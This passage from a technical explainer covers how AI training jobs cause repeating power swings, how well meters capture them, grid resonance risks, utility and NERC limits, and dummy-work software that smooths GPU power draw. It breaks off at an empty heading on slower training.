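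Utilities also have trouble measuring the swings, because a control room's ordinary monitoring system, SCADA, typically collects a reading only every one to five seconds. At Dominion, each cycle of the swing lasted 2.5 seconds, so readings fell at arbitrary points in the cycle and the overload alarm turned on and off.

Phasor measurement units (PMUs) are faster, estimating the size and timing of the grid's voltage and current waves usually 30 to 120 times a second. In *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) consider them reliable for oscillations between about 0.1 and 2 Hz. They write that training iterations typically cause swings at 0.1–1 Hz, within that range. Faster variations while the GPUs compute may reach 5–59 Hz, where PMUs are much less dependable.

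Phasor measurement units (PMUs) can understate both the size and the frequency of an oscillation. In October 2024, a PMU reporting 30 times a second at the connection of a large cryptocurrency mine in Texas recorded an oscillation of 25 MW, from trough to peak, at about 7.5 Hz. A recorder at the same place, taking 1,200 samples a second, showed that the true oscillation was 50 MW at about 23 Hz. Thirty readings a second are too few to follow 23 Hz, so the oscillation appeared at roughly the difference between the two rates, an error called aliasing. The PMU's internal filter, which suppresses frequencies far from the grid's own, had removed half of the amplitude.

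The Texas load wasn't training a model, and oscillations can also start in a data center's electrical equipment. Meier, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Large Loads*, describe a test in which a data center company ran all its servers at full load and then idled them together. At high load, the site's 40 UPS units began to oscillate. The cause was the control circuit in the units' input stage, and adjusting it stopped the oscillation. Dominion also traced a 14.7 Hz oscillation to UPS equipment. These faults are easier to distinguish from training swings when they oscillate much faster than any plausible training cadence, as the 14.7 Hz one did.

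Even an accurate meter at the grid connection point records only the data center's total draw from the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* points out that a drop in computing work and a switch to backup power can look identical in the meter's readings. GPU data records what the chips were doing, but not how the equipment between them and the grid changed that draw.

### How little data is public

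*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, a November 2026 review of 160 documents, includes a catalog of field evidence with 19 entries. Most of them record how data centers or cryptocurrency mines reacted to grid faults, and only the Dominion record describes a repeating swing in computing load. The catalog omits the H100 trace from Choukse and colleagues. Chatterjee and colleagues also reproduce a load profile of an unnamed AI data center from a NERC white paper. Even with a few more such traces, measurements of repeating swings would still be scarce.

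Simulations are plentiful by comparison. According to the review, almost all simulation studies of oscillations and related effects use load profiles that are synthetic or derived from computing telemetry. The review lists six types of model that researchers have applied to forced oscillations (grid oscillations driven by an outside periodic source) or to other oscillations below the grid's frequency. The best evidence is simulation alone for five of the types and telemetry or equipment parameters for the sixth. No electrical measurement of such an oscillation supports any of the six. One person graded all the documents, so some grades may be debatable, but that is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

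People who work on the problem also complain that data are scarce. In written questions and answers from a grid measurement webinar, published by NASPI (2026), a US group that promotes such measurements, an attendee calls data center waveforms "very hard to come by" and adds that very few public ones come from real facilities. ESIG (2026), an association of power system engineers, reports that utilities frequently lack sufficiently detailed information on how large loads ramp. *Non-Conforming Load Pattern Analysis* (Ghosh, Luthra and colleagues, 2026), also from Dominion, notes that transmission operators often can't see how customers connected through local distribution networks use their power.

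### Scaling up to current sites

Meier and colleagues estimate that the large data centers and other large loads expected over the next five years will be 500 MW to 1.5 GW per site. No public trace covers a training job of that size, so any estimate of its power swings has to scale up data from a smaller one. The table does this in three ways. The first uses the Dominion site. The second uses the largest two-second power change in the training cluster measured by Patel and colleagues. The third uses Mughees and colleagues' description of facility power falling to 20–25%, and assumes the site was running at full capacity beforehand.

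| Basis | Swing as share of capacity | 500 MW site | 1.5 GW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion record | 10–15% | 50–75 MW | 150–225 MW |
| Patel and colleagues | 37.5% | 188 MW | 563 MW |
| Mughees and colleagues | 75–80% | 375–400 MW | 1,125–1,200 MW |

The rows differ by a factor of more than five, mostly because nobody outside the companies knows how far power dips at full scale. The third row is best read as an upper limit for a complete stop. Still, Oracle's figure of "hundreds of megawatts" is plausible without unusual conditions. A 100 MW swing would require a site of roughly 670 MW to 1 GW at the Dominion site's percentages, or about 270 MW at the percentage from Patel and colleagues.

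These estimates assume that the swing grows in proportion to the site's power, which holds only if a single synchronous job grows with the site. If four equal jobs with unrelated timing shared a 1.5 GW site, their combined swing would typically be half the value in the table. The estimates also exclude the effect of any equipment or software that the operator has installed to smooth the load.

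## What harm do the swings do, and what limits do utilities set?

A single swing of tens of megawatts would do little harm to a regional grid. When Chaudhary and colleagues added a 100,000-GPU cluster to a model of the New England grid, its 67 MW swing came to 1.1% of the total load. But a training job repeats the swing every few seconds for weeks, and a grid has natural frequencies at which small, regular swings add up.

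### Resonance

Most power plants contain heavy rotors that spin in step with the grid's voltage. When load rises in one region, the generators there slow slightly and fall behind those in other regions. More power then flows in from the other regions and pulls them forward, and they overshoot. The two groups of generators swing against each other, more weakly each time, until they settle. Engineers call each such pattern of swinging a mode.

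A mode's damping ratio, $\zeta$, describes how fast its oscillations die away. At a ratio of 0.03, the lightest damping that Chaudhary and colleagues consider, an oscillation loses about 17% of its amplitude each cycle, compared with about 47% at 0.10.

If a load swings at the mode's own frequency, each push arrives before the effect of the last one has died away. The oscillation grows until damping removes as much in each cycle as the load adds. In the two-region model that Chaudhary's team uses, the power surging back and forth between the regions is proportional to

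$$G = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-r^2)^2 + (2\zeta r)^2}}$$

where $r$ is the load's frequency divided by the mode's. A very slow swing has a gain $G$ of 1. At exact resonance $r$ is 1, and the gain is $1/(2\zeta)$. The table applies the formula to a mode at 0.6 Hz.

| Frequency of the load | Time per iteration | Gain at 3% damping | Gain at 10% damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 Hz | 3.3 s | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 Hz | 2.5 s | 1.8 | 1.8 |
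| 0.5 Hz | 2.0 s | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 Hz | 1.7 s | 16.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 Hz | 1.1 s | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 Hz | 0.8 s | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Damping makes a large difference at 0.6 Hz and almost none at other frequencies. The main frequency component of the 67 MW swing has an amplitude of 25 MW, and about 64% of that drives the 0.6 Hz mode. With 3% damping, this produces a 266 MW oscillation on the lines between the regions.

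### Which equipment responds

Whole regions of the grid swing against each other at frequencies below about 1 Hz. Chaudhary and colleagues cite measured modes of this kind at 0.16–0.32 Hz in the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of the eastern United States and Canada. Training iterations of 3.1 to 6.3 seconds would match those frequencies. The estimate of 5.9 seconds for Llama 3 405B falls in that range, as does the 5-second period of the 0.2 Hz swing, the most common pattern at the data center in Virginia.

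A single power plant, or a few plants close together, can swing against the rest of the grid at about 1 to 2.5 Hz. Jobs with iterations shorter than a second can reach this band directly, and slower jobs reach it through their harmonics.

Power swings above about 7 Hz can damage turbine shafts. A large steam turbine and its generator consist of several heavy rotors on one long shaft, and the rotors can twist against each other, which fatigues the metal if repeated. A 1 Hz training swing is weak at these frequencies. If it spends half of each cycle at high power, its seventh harmonic has an amplitude of 9% of the swing, and the 50-millisecond ramps of the server power supplies remove about a fifth of that. Faster variations in power are more likely to twist the shaft. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* mentions fluctuations of 5–30 Hz while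 the GPUs compute, and faulty UPS controls can also oscillate in this range.

### The Florida event of January 2019

A periodic disturbance can travel far across the Eastern Interconnection. In January 2019, a faulty steam turbine in Florida produced a 200 MW oscillation at 0.25 Hz. Chaudhary and colleagues, citing NERC, report that it reached New England at 50 MW and lasted 18 minutes, or about 270 cycles.

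The power draw of a training job with four-second iterations would oscillate at the same frequency. At a swing of 667 W per GPU, the job would need about 300,000 GPUs to match the Florida plant, assuming the 200 MW is measured from trough to peak. That is more than twice the size of Meta's 129,000-GPU cluster, but the gigawatt sites now under construction could reach it.

Grid operators can end an event like this by taking the faulty plant offline. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* points out that a data center is a customer doing its normal work, so operators can't simply disconnect it. The paper also notes that utilities had similar trouble decades ago with particle accelerators, arc furnaces and smelters.

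### Simulations with many data centers

Ko and Zhu used their randomized load model to test a 179-bus model of the western North American grid, with 60.8 GW of load, and a 140-bus model of the northeastern grid, with 27.7 GW. (A bus is a point where lines, generators or loads connect.) They placed seven 1 GW data centers in the western model and three in the northeastern one, about 11% of the load in each.

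Only 20% of each site's power went to the fluctuating AI workload. With 90% of that in one main job and an average dip of 30%, that job's power would swing by about 54 MW per site, or 5% of capacity, compared with 10–15% at the site in Virginia. The table shows the trough-to-peak change in grid frequency at the generator with the largest oscillation.

| Case | Frequency swing |
|---|---|
| Western model, baseline | About 0.2 Hz |
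| Western model, generators' inertia halved | More than 0.4 Hz |
| Western model, seven generators replaced with renewables | Less than the baseline |
| Western model, low inertia, data centers tripled to 34.5% of load | About 0.5 Hz |
| Northeastern model, baseline | About 0.1 Hz |

Inertia is the resistance of the spinning rotors to changes in speed, and a grid with less of it is normally easier to disturb. Here, the switch to renewables reduced the disturbance despite lowering inertia, because it removed a mode at 1.06 Hz, close to the dominant frequency of the data centers.

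Ko and Zhu found that spreading the data centers out made the oscillations worse than grouping them in one area, contrary to what they had expected, because the scattered sites excited more modes. But in one run with grouped data centers, voltage at a bus fell to 84% of its normal level and the simulation failed. Cadences confined to 0.95–1.05 Hz caused larger oscillations than cadences spread over 0.5–1.5 Hz. Cutting the load's fluctuations by 50–90% worked considerably better than adding damping at the generators, which were spread across the grid.

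A serious weakness of these results is that both grid models contain unstable modes, including ones at 0.85, 1.06 and 1.44 Hz in the western model. An unstable mode grows after any small disturbance, with or without a data center, and no operator would knowingly run a grid in that condition. Comparisons between cases are still informative, and the data centers clearly drove the 1 Hz oscillation in the western baseline, because grid frequency closely followed their demand. But the same load would probably move the frequency of a real grid with stable modes by less than 0.2 Hz. The modest share of fluctuating power biases the results the other way, toward smaller swings, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

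### Simulations of stable grids

*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, a September 2026 paper, starts from grids whose modes are all stable. Its smallest model has four buses and a 1,500 MW load, including a data center that averages 150 MW. The researchers made the data center's power follow a square wave at the frequency of the nearest mode and increased the swing in steps.

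On the weakest version of this grid, the oscillation stayed bounded when the load swung by 140 MW from trough to peak. At 160 MW the voltage collapsed, even though the mode had a damping ratio of almost 25%. When the researchers cut the generator's damping to a tenth of its original value, the limit fell to about 82 MW. Moving the load's frequency to 10% below the mode's frequency raised that limit to 149 MW, and moving it to 10% above raised it to 273 MW.

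The collapse at a 160 MW swing shows that a grid can appear stable in a study of small disturbances and still fail under large, repeated ones. It should not worry operators of ordinary sites too much, because a data center averaging 150 MW would have to swing between 70 and 230 MW on a deliberately weak grid.

A second model, with two areas joined by a weak connection, had its critical mode at 0.624 Hz. The frequency of the strongest response fell as the swing grew, from 0.621 Hz at 50 MW to 0.602 Hz at 100 MW and 0.571 Hz at 150 MW. Telling an operator to avoid only 0.624 Hz would therefore be poor advice for a large job. Loads at 0.201 and 0.120 Hz also caused large oscillations, because their third and fifth harmonics, respectively, were about 0.602 Hz.

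The third model has fourteen generators in five areas. The researchers placed two data centers near each other and had each one's power draw swing by 10 MW. The voltage oscillation roughly doubled when both rose and fell together, but dropped to about 3% of what a single site caused when one ran half a cycle behind the other. The paper suggests that scheduling work across data centers could exploit this, though a small drift in either site's rhythm would make the swings reinforce each other instead of canceling.

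### A safe cluster size

Chaudhary and colleagues turn the question around and ask how many GPUs a grid can accept. They set a limit of 0.05 Hz on how far grid frequency may move from its average. At resonance, the largest safe cluster is

$$N_{\min} = \frac{8\pi E\,\Delta f\,\zeta f_k}{B^2 f_s\,a}$$

where $E$ is a measure of the kinetic energy in the two groups of rotors, $\Delta f$ the frequency limit, $f_k$ the mode's frequency, $B$ the share of the push that acts on the mode, $f_s$ the grid's 60 Hz, and $a$ the amplitude that each GPU adds to the main spectral line. For GPUs that compute 80% of the time, $a$ is 249 W.

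The 39-bus New England model has one mode of oscillation between regions, at 0.6 Hz. The limit is 66,900 GPUs with 3% damping and 222,900 with 10% damping. At 3% damping, a 100,000-GPU job with iterations of 1.67 seconds would move the grid frequency by 0.075 Hz and pass the frequency limit within ten seconds. Lengthening the iterations to 2.5 seconds would reduce the movement to 0.010 Hz. The job would also have to avoid iterations of about 3.3 seconds, because its second harmonic would then match the mode's frequency.

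The study also estimates that the slower modes of the Eastern Interconnection would make the limit about three times tighter, but this estimate uses the kinetic energy of the New England model. The safe cluster size grows in proportion to kinetic energy, and the full interconnection has far more of it, so the true limit there should be much looser. The formula also assumes that movements are small enough for the resonant frequency to stay fixed. It is useful for comparing iteration times on a known grid, but the GPU counts don't apply to other grids.

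No published measurement shows a training job causing a large oscillation across a grid.

### Damage inside data centers

Physical damage has been reported closer to the chips. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) describes a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with more than three dozen people in the power and data center industries. Almost all said the physical stress on these facilities was evident. The sources for the specific claims vary widely in quality.

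| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| Gas turbines cracked at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis | One unnamed person; xAI's parent company, SpaceX, didn't respond |
| Turbines cracked at much smaller data centers in the UK | Andrew Cunningham, chief executive of GeoPura |
| Cranks broke off small gas engines | Several unnamed people |
| Operators had to replace smoothing batteries within months or even weeks | Uptime Institute and unnamed people who work with operators |
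| Some facilities run only about 80% of the time | One unnamed person involved in financing |

The named source for the claim about cracked turbines is Cunningham, whose company has a commercial interest in the problem because it supplies hydrogen for fuel cells that smooth power at some sites. The battery claim is better supported, because Uptime Institute advises many operators and doesn't depend on one product. Neither claim includes a count of failures. The 80% figure is the weakest evidence of damage from swings, since a new data center can be offline for many reasons.

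The swings could plausibly crack turbines. A generator has to supply each change in load, and the change in torque passes through its shaft. Many generators share the swing on a large grid, but a data center that makes its own power may have only a few. A 1 Hz swing puts the machinery through 86,400 cycles a day, or 4.7 million over a 54-day training run. Metal can crack after enough cycles, even if each load is far too small to break it on its own. The swings also wear batteries, which charge or discharge a little with each dip and recovery. But turbines also crack because of manufacturing defects or frequent starts, and the article cites no inspection that rules these out.

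Drew Baglino, whose company Heron Power Electronics makes equipment to manage power fluctuations, told Malik that a 1 GW facility may draw 1.5 GW "for a split second". This claim deserves more doubt because rack power supplies normally keep the GPUs' brief peaks from reaching the building, and no public power trace of a whole facility shows such a peak.

The investigation also reports a delay at a planned 2.67 GW campus in West Texas. Chris James, chief executive of the developer Joulent, said that extra engineering time had delayed the first power delivery from 2027 to 2028. The August 6 version links the extra time to a reliability requirement from Microsoft. A later version, published by Carrier Management (2026), no longer mentions Microsoft and adds a statement from James that load, generation, storage and grid connection all affect one another. Neither version attributes the delay to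 training swings alone.

### Sudden disconnections have another cause

The sudden loss of many data centers at once is a different problem from these swings, though news coverage often combines the two. On July 22, 2026, about 3,800 MW of data center load in Virginia switched to backup power after a fault on a 230,000-volt line. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, it was the largest such event that PJM, the regional grid operator, had experienced. The line's protection worked correctly, but the data centers disconnected because their own equipment reacted to the brief drop in voltage.

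A UPS switches to its batteries when the incoming voltage falls too low, and some units count the dips and switch after the third. In July 2024, automatic equipment in Virginia repeatedly tried to reconnect a faulty line, causing six dips in about 82 seconds. Roughly 1,500 MW of load then stayed off the grid for hours. In the 2026 event, the first data centers to disconnect raised the network's voltage, which caused others to disconnect too.

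A grid fault can cause a data center to disconnect whether it trains AI models or hosts websites, and even a perfectly smooth load would not prevent this. The disconnection happens once, while training swings start inside the data center and repeat. Utilities deal with disconnections through ride-through rules, which say how deep and how long a voltage dip a facility must tolerate and how soon it must return to normal. In Texas, a rule in force since August 2026 requires large computing loads to recover at least 90% of their power within 2 seconds.

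These rules can conflict with limits on fast changes in load. If a fault cut a 500 MW site to zero, the Texas rule would require it to recover 450 MW in 2 seconds, an average of 225 MW per second. A utility that also limits ramp rates has to make an exception for recovery. Ontario's draft requirements set no ramp limit during such a recovery.

### Three kinds of limit

A utility can limit the power swings from AI training in three ways. It can set a ramp-rate limit on how fast power changes, a permitted range between the highest and lowest power within a given period, and a cap on the strength of the swing at each frequency.

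Ramp-rate limits alone do little to limit slow swings. If a utility allowed 10 MW per second, a load that rose and fell steadily once a second could swing by only 5 MW, but one with a five-second cycle could swing by 25 MW. The slower load is the one that might match a mode of oscillation between regions of the grid. A permitted range for power limits slow swings too, but it applies equally to harmless and resonant frequencies, and it also restricts single steps when a job starts or stops.

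*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that Southern Company, a utility group in the southeastern United States, caps variations in a facility's power at the grid connection point. Its May 2026 requirements set the cap at 10 MW for frequencies from 0.1 to 5 Hz and at 2.5 MW for frequencies above 5 Hz and up to 55 Hz. Engineers evaluate the spectrum in steps of 0.1 Hz. The 2.5 MW cap covers the range in which turbine shafts can resonate, which is probably why it is stricter.

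If the 10 MW limit refers to the amplitude of a spectral line, a square wave that spends half its time at high power could swing by 15.7 MW. One that spends 80% of its time at high power could swing by 26.7 MW, which is the swing of about 40,000 H100s at the per-GPU figure above. The Virginia data center's swing of 10–15 MW would be within the limit. The next table applies the 10 MW limit to the swings estimated earlier for larger sites, assuming equal time at high and low power.

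| Site and basis for the swing | Swing | Main line's amplitude | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MW, at 15% as in Virginia | 75 MW | 48 MW | 79% |
| 500 MW, at 37.5% as in Patel and colleagues' cluster | 188 MW | 120 MW | 92% |
| 1.5 GW, at 15% | 225 MW | 143 MW | 93% |
| 1.5 GW, at 37.5% | 563 MW | 358 MW | 97% |

The cap is the same number of megawatts for every site, so larger sites must smooth a larger share of their swing. For a 1 Hz square wave, only the lower-frequency cap matters, because the harmonics above 5 Hz stay under 2.5 MW if the main line stays under 10 MW. The higher-frequency cap is more relevant to UPS faults and to rapid variations while GPUs compute. Irregular timing makes compliance a little easier because it can spread one line over two of the 0.1 Hz steps.

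A cap on each site's swings does not limit the combined swing across sites. Fuller (2026), in *Emerging Performance Requirements from a Utility Perspective*, puts Southern Company's signed contracts with large loads at 10 GW, with another 10 GW in late-stage negotiations. Ten gigawatts would be twenty 500 MW sites. If each swung by its full 10 MW limit at the same frequency and in step, their combined amplitude would be 200 MW. If their timing were unrelated, it would typically be about 45 MW, and jobs with different cadences would not share a frequency. The worst case is therefore unlikely, but a utility can't rule it out by checking one site at a time.

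Checking that a site stays within a limit is also harder than setting the limit. Southern Company monitors a site's performance for a trial period before declaring it fully ready, and continues monitoring afterward. The later monitoring matters most for training swings, because a new model or batch size can change how often the swings occur long after the trial ends.

Few other utilities have published comparable numbers. ESIG recommends that requirements for large loads cover ramp rates and repeated cycling at both low and high frequencies. Its *Large Load Performance Requirements* lists final documents from several North American operators, including Dominion, and a draft from Ontario. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* compares fifteen requirement documents. Most of the detail in them concerns ride-through, and the review gives oscillation caps only for Southern Company.

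### What NERC has done

NERC had already issued a Level 2 alert on large loads in September 2025. In it, NERC recommended measures for modeling, studies and commissioning to utilities, planners and grid operators, and encouraged them to work with the owners of the loads.

The Level 3 alert of May 2026 goes further and is directly relevant to oscillation. Chaudhary and colleagues write that it directs planners to identify vulnerable areas and operators to issue instructions to large computing loads, but gives no numerical test for which training jobs are dangerous. Responses were due by August 3. The alert binds only companies registered with NERC, so it will affect most data centers through their utility's demands, although Malik describes it as requiring action from big data centers.

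The alert also sets a minimum standard for the computer models that planners use. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* explains that this minimum, a model called PERC1, describes when a load stops drawing power after a voltage dip and how it resumes. PERC1 therefore suits studies of disconnections, but planners studying resonance must add the training swing separately.

NERC's reliability guideline *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) has a section on reducing oscillations, as well as sections on voltage and frequency. NERC's guidelines are voluntary for utilities.

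NERC's board adopted its first reliability standards for computing loads on October 26, 2026, for filing with the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. As of November, they were not yet enforceable. One covers interconnection, studies and modeling data, which could make utilities ask about training swings before a site connects. For now, a data center has to meet a numerical limit on those swings only if its utility has written one into the connection requirements.

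## How does dummy work smooth the swings?

An operator can keep a training job's power steady by giving the GPUs dummy work whenever the real work pauses. The dummy work serves only to use electricity, and the software discards its results. This method needs no new equipment, so companies can try it on their existing clusters.

The best-known example is a setting in PyTorch, an open-source software library for training models. Dylan Patel, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters* that Meta accidentally released the code in the public version of PyTorch. He says the setting made GPUs "compute fake numbers" while they exchanged weights, so that sudden changes in power wouldn't damage power plants. A later article by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, including Patel,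 gives the setting's name as "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup=1", so the two accounts aren't independent.

PyTorch's documentation page for settings of this kind, *miscellaneous environment variables*, doesn't list this one, and web searches for its name turn up no code. Meta could have left the setting undocumented, renamed it or deleted it, so this doesn't disprove Dylan Patel's story. A later paper by Meta engineers, *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026), describes similar software that fills power dips with dummy work. Users switch it on with a single environment variable (a named value that a program reads when it runs). However, the engineers rejected a version triggered from within PyTorch because it would have required too many changes to the library. This software is therefore probably not the code in Patel's story, though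 Meta may have had an earlier version.

### The control loop

Most dummy-work software reacts to what the GPU is doing. It repeats four steps:

1. Measure how busy the GPU is.
2. If activity falls below a set level, launch a series of matrix multiplications. These use the same arithmetic units as training and can draw about as much power.
3. Check whether the training job has started computing again.
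4. If it has, stop the dummy work at once, so that the two don't compete for the chip.

The third step is difficult because the GPU's activity counters cover the whole chip and don't separate one program from another, according to Choukse and colleagues. Once dummy work is running, the counters show a busy chip whether or not training has resumed. Firefly, the system these Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia engineers built, therefore has to pause its dummy work at intervals and read the counters again.

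Choukse and colleagues rejected the seemingly simpler option of launching the dummy work from the communication software, which runs at every all-reduce. Power falls when the last of several computations ends, not when communication begins. The first transfers overlap with the backward pass, so dummy work launched with them would slow down the computation that the other GPUs are waiting for. It would also miss some dips, such as the idle time of late pipeline stages at the start of an iteration.

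Software can plan for some other pauses without sensing anything. *EasyRider* describes a test with two GPUs in which the training program multiplied matrices before the first iteration, gradually raising power to its training level over a period such as 30 seconds. When one GPU stopped to save a checkpoint, the other ran extra dummy work to keep their combined power near normal. The program controlled the average power by multiplying matrices for part of each short time window and sleeping for the rest. A large cluster could start gradually in the same way, or bring its GPUs up to power in groups, as Choukse and colleagues suggest.

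Using a useful job as the extra computation, such as a low-priority job for another customer, would require the software to save and restore that job's state around every dip. This would delay the smoothing and slow the main job. Multiplying meaningless matrices is wasteful, but the software can stop at any time without losing anything, which is why Oracle also chose meaningless work.

### How quickly the software must react

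Dummy work that starts late leaves a short dip in power at the beginning of each pause. The formula for a square wave's spectrum gives the share of the main spectral line that remains:

$$\frac{\sin(\pi f \tau)}{\sin(\pi f D)}$$

where $f$ is the cadence, $\tau$ the reaction time and $D$ the length of the original dip. This assumes that the dummy work restores power completely and stops the instant training resumes. The last column of the table is for a fine-tuning job with 10.2-second iterations. Its values for 25 and 100 ms agree with those of Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*.

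| Reaction time | 1 Hz, 0.5 s dips | 1 Hz, 0.2 s dips | 0.1 Hz, 4.5 s dips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 1.6% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 25 ms | 8% | 13% | 0.8% |
| 100 ms | 31% | 53% | 3.1% |

The GPU's reliable 100 ms readings are fast enough for the slow fine-tuning job, but when a 1 Hz job has short dips, dummy work based on them still leaves about half of the main line. The readings are too slow to help with faster swings. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a 20 Hz swing, which would require the software to launch new dummy work every 50 ms.

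To meet Southern Company's 10 MW cap, the larger sites considered earlier would need to cut their main line by 79–97%. With 1 Hz swings and half-second dips, the software would have to react within 67 ms for the smallest of those cuts and within 10 ms for the largest. A 100 ms sensor would be too slow at all of these sites.

A reaction time of 5 ms would bring the main line under the cap at every site, but the largest site would still exceed the stricter cap that applies above 5 Hz. The harmonics of a very short dip are all of similar strength, instead of fading quickly as they do for a long dip. For the 563 MW swing estimated for a 1.5 GW site, the line at 6 Hz would have an amplitude of about 5 MW, twice that cap.

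Firefly is fast because it reads activity counters every millisecond. This uses many processor cores and much of the bandwidth between the processors and the GPUs, which could become a problem as training jobs need more of both.

Oracle uses a timing test instead. Its software repeatedly sends the GPU a tiny program that does almost nothing, at low priority, and measures how long the program takes to finish. On an idle chip it finishes quickly, while on a busy one it waits in a queue. Two thresholds divide the results into three ranges:

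| Time for the tiny program | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Short | The GPU is idle | Start dummy work |
| Medium | The GPU is active | Change nothing |
| Long | Training and dummy work are competing | Stop dummy work |

Timing the tiny program avoids Firefly's regular pauses, because a slow run shows directly that the two workloads are interfering with each other. A single run is too noisy, so the software averages many. In Oracle's example, it sends 100 and waits at most 25 microseconds for each, for a total of at most 2.5 ms. The loop then reacts after about two such measurements, or roughly 5 ms.

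The drawback is that queue time doesn't measure power directly. Two computations can keep a GPU equally busy but draw very different amounts of power. An idle GPU may also lower its clock speed, which slows the test program and makes the GPU look busier than it is. Oracle corrects for clock speed and checks the result against slower power readings. It also has to calibrate the thresholds for each type of machine and reserve a processor thread for every GPU.

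Ardestani and colleagues keep dummy work running alongside Meta's training jobs all the time instead of starting it when power dips. Meta's power monitoring was too slow to trigger it, because the power supplies in its racks average their readings over one second and the system logs them only every few seconds. The dummy work runs on each of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors, the many small processors that make up the chip, and continuously times its own instructions. If they take longer than a preset threshold, the training job must be using the same hardware, and the dummy work stops on that multiprocessor. The description doesn't cover what makes it resume.

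The engineers designed the dummy work to use as little of the chip as possible apart from the arithmetic units. It uses only numbers created in registers, the tiny data stores beside those units, so it takes no space in the GPU's cache or main memory. Training is often short of memory capacity and bandwidth, so this design avoids one of the main ways the dummy work could interfere with training.

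### Tests on real hardware

Meta has published the strongest evidence that dummy work can smooth a whole facility. Ardestani and colleagues describe a 150 MW data center with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs across five buildings. The dummy work alone makes one GPU draw nearly 800 W. They include a power trace from a region-scale training cluster and report that, with the dummy-work software running, the training pulses are "completely mitigated". The training job ran less than 3% slower.

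A result from a working cluster deserves more weight than a simulation, but "completely" may overstate it. The paper gives no spectrum and no figure in megawatts for the swing before or after, and it doesn't name the sensor that recorded the trace. Meta's rack sensors report one-second averages, which would hide a 1 Hz swing entirely. They would show a slower pulse, but might miss the brief dip left at the start of each pause. The trace therefore supports the claim that the large swings disappeared, but it is weaker evidence about small or fast ones, which a verifier outside the building would also need to know about.

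Meta let each GPU draw up to 1,020 W during training. If that fell to the 800 W of the dummy work alone, the cluster's power would still swing by 220 W per GPU, or 18 MW in total. For the pulses to vanish, the GPUs must have stayed closer to their training power during the pauses. They may well have done so, since sending and receiving data also takes power, and a training job doesn't always run at the limit. The size of any remaining swing probably depends on the job.

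There is less evidence for the other two systems. Choukse and colleagues report that Firefly could raise a GPU's power to its full TDP with a slowdown of less than 5%. Firefly would therefore be useful where a utility's limits are too tight for a power floor set in the GPU, which can go no higher than 90% of TDP on the GB200. Choukse and colleagues don't show a power trace of Firefly running or state how many GPUs they tested it on.

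Oracle shows a trace in which power stays fairly steady as the main workload stops and starts, but that workload is synthetic and the plot covers only GPU power. The company writes that it could validate the software quickly against real training jobs, with minimal loss of performance. It gives no numbers for the remaining swing or the slowdown.

### The energy cost

Filling a dip uses as much extra energy as the dip would have saved. If dips take up a share $s$ of the time, and power falls by a fraction $\delta$ during each one, filling them completely raises the GPUs' energy use by

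$$\frac{s\,\delta}{1 - s\,\delta}$$

| Share of time in dips | Power falls by 22% | By 50% | By 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| 20% | 5% | 11% | 19% |
| 44% | 11% | 28% | 54% |

A job that spends a long time waiting in each iteration therefore loses time and also wastes electricity on dummy work. Overlapping most of its communication with computation reduces both losses.

The bottom left value corresponds to a real job. Parshall used power logs from 16 H100s that were fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In each iteration, the GPUs drew about 11 kW for 5.7 seconds and about 8.6 kW for 4.5 seconds. Holding them at the higher level throughout would have added 10.9–11.7% to their energy use. This range is calculated, since nobody ran dummy work during the job. It comes from an appendix that Parshall says was written by AI, but the formula above gives almost the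 same answer from the rounded power levels.

The dips in this job were shallow but unusually long, partly because some of the model's data had to move to and from the processors' memory. Large training runs tend to have shorter and often deeper dips. The simulation of a 90% power floor on a production trace, described earlier, gave a similar figure of 10.5% extra energy, and Choukse and colleagues expect software to use about as much extra energy as the floor. Two estimates near 11% are reassuring, but as the table shows, other jobs could easily use half or twice as much extra energy.

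The increase is smaller as a share of the whole site's electricity. Parshall puts it at about 4% for the fine-tuning job, because GPUs use less than half the electricity in a small installation with ordinary air conditioning. That figure appears to leave out the power needed to remove the extra heat. Including it, at the 60% cooling overhead Parshall assumes elsewhere, would raise the increase to between 6% and 7%. GPUs account for a larger share of the power in large AI clusters, typically over 70% in Meta's racks, so 11% more GPU energy would mean about 8% more for the rack.

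Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say dummy work costs tens of millions of dollars a year at gigawatt scale, but they don't show a calculation. The figure is plausible. A site that draws an average of 1 GW uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $526 million at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour. If dummy work raised the site's energy use by 4%, it would add about $21 million a year, and an 8% increase would add about $42 million.

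Dummy work also takes up power capacity that a site could use for training. Ardestani and colleagues argue that AI data centers are now limited more by the supply of power than by its price. Circuit breakers tolerate brief overloads, so Meta manages its equipment by average power. Its software starts lowering the GPUs' power limits when the seven-second average approaches 97% of what a piece of equipment can carry. Filling the dips raises that average even if the peaks stay the same, which leaves less room to run the GPUs faster. Ardestani and colleagues don't estimate how much this reduces performance.

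### Slower training

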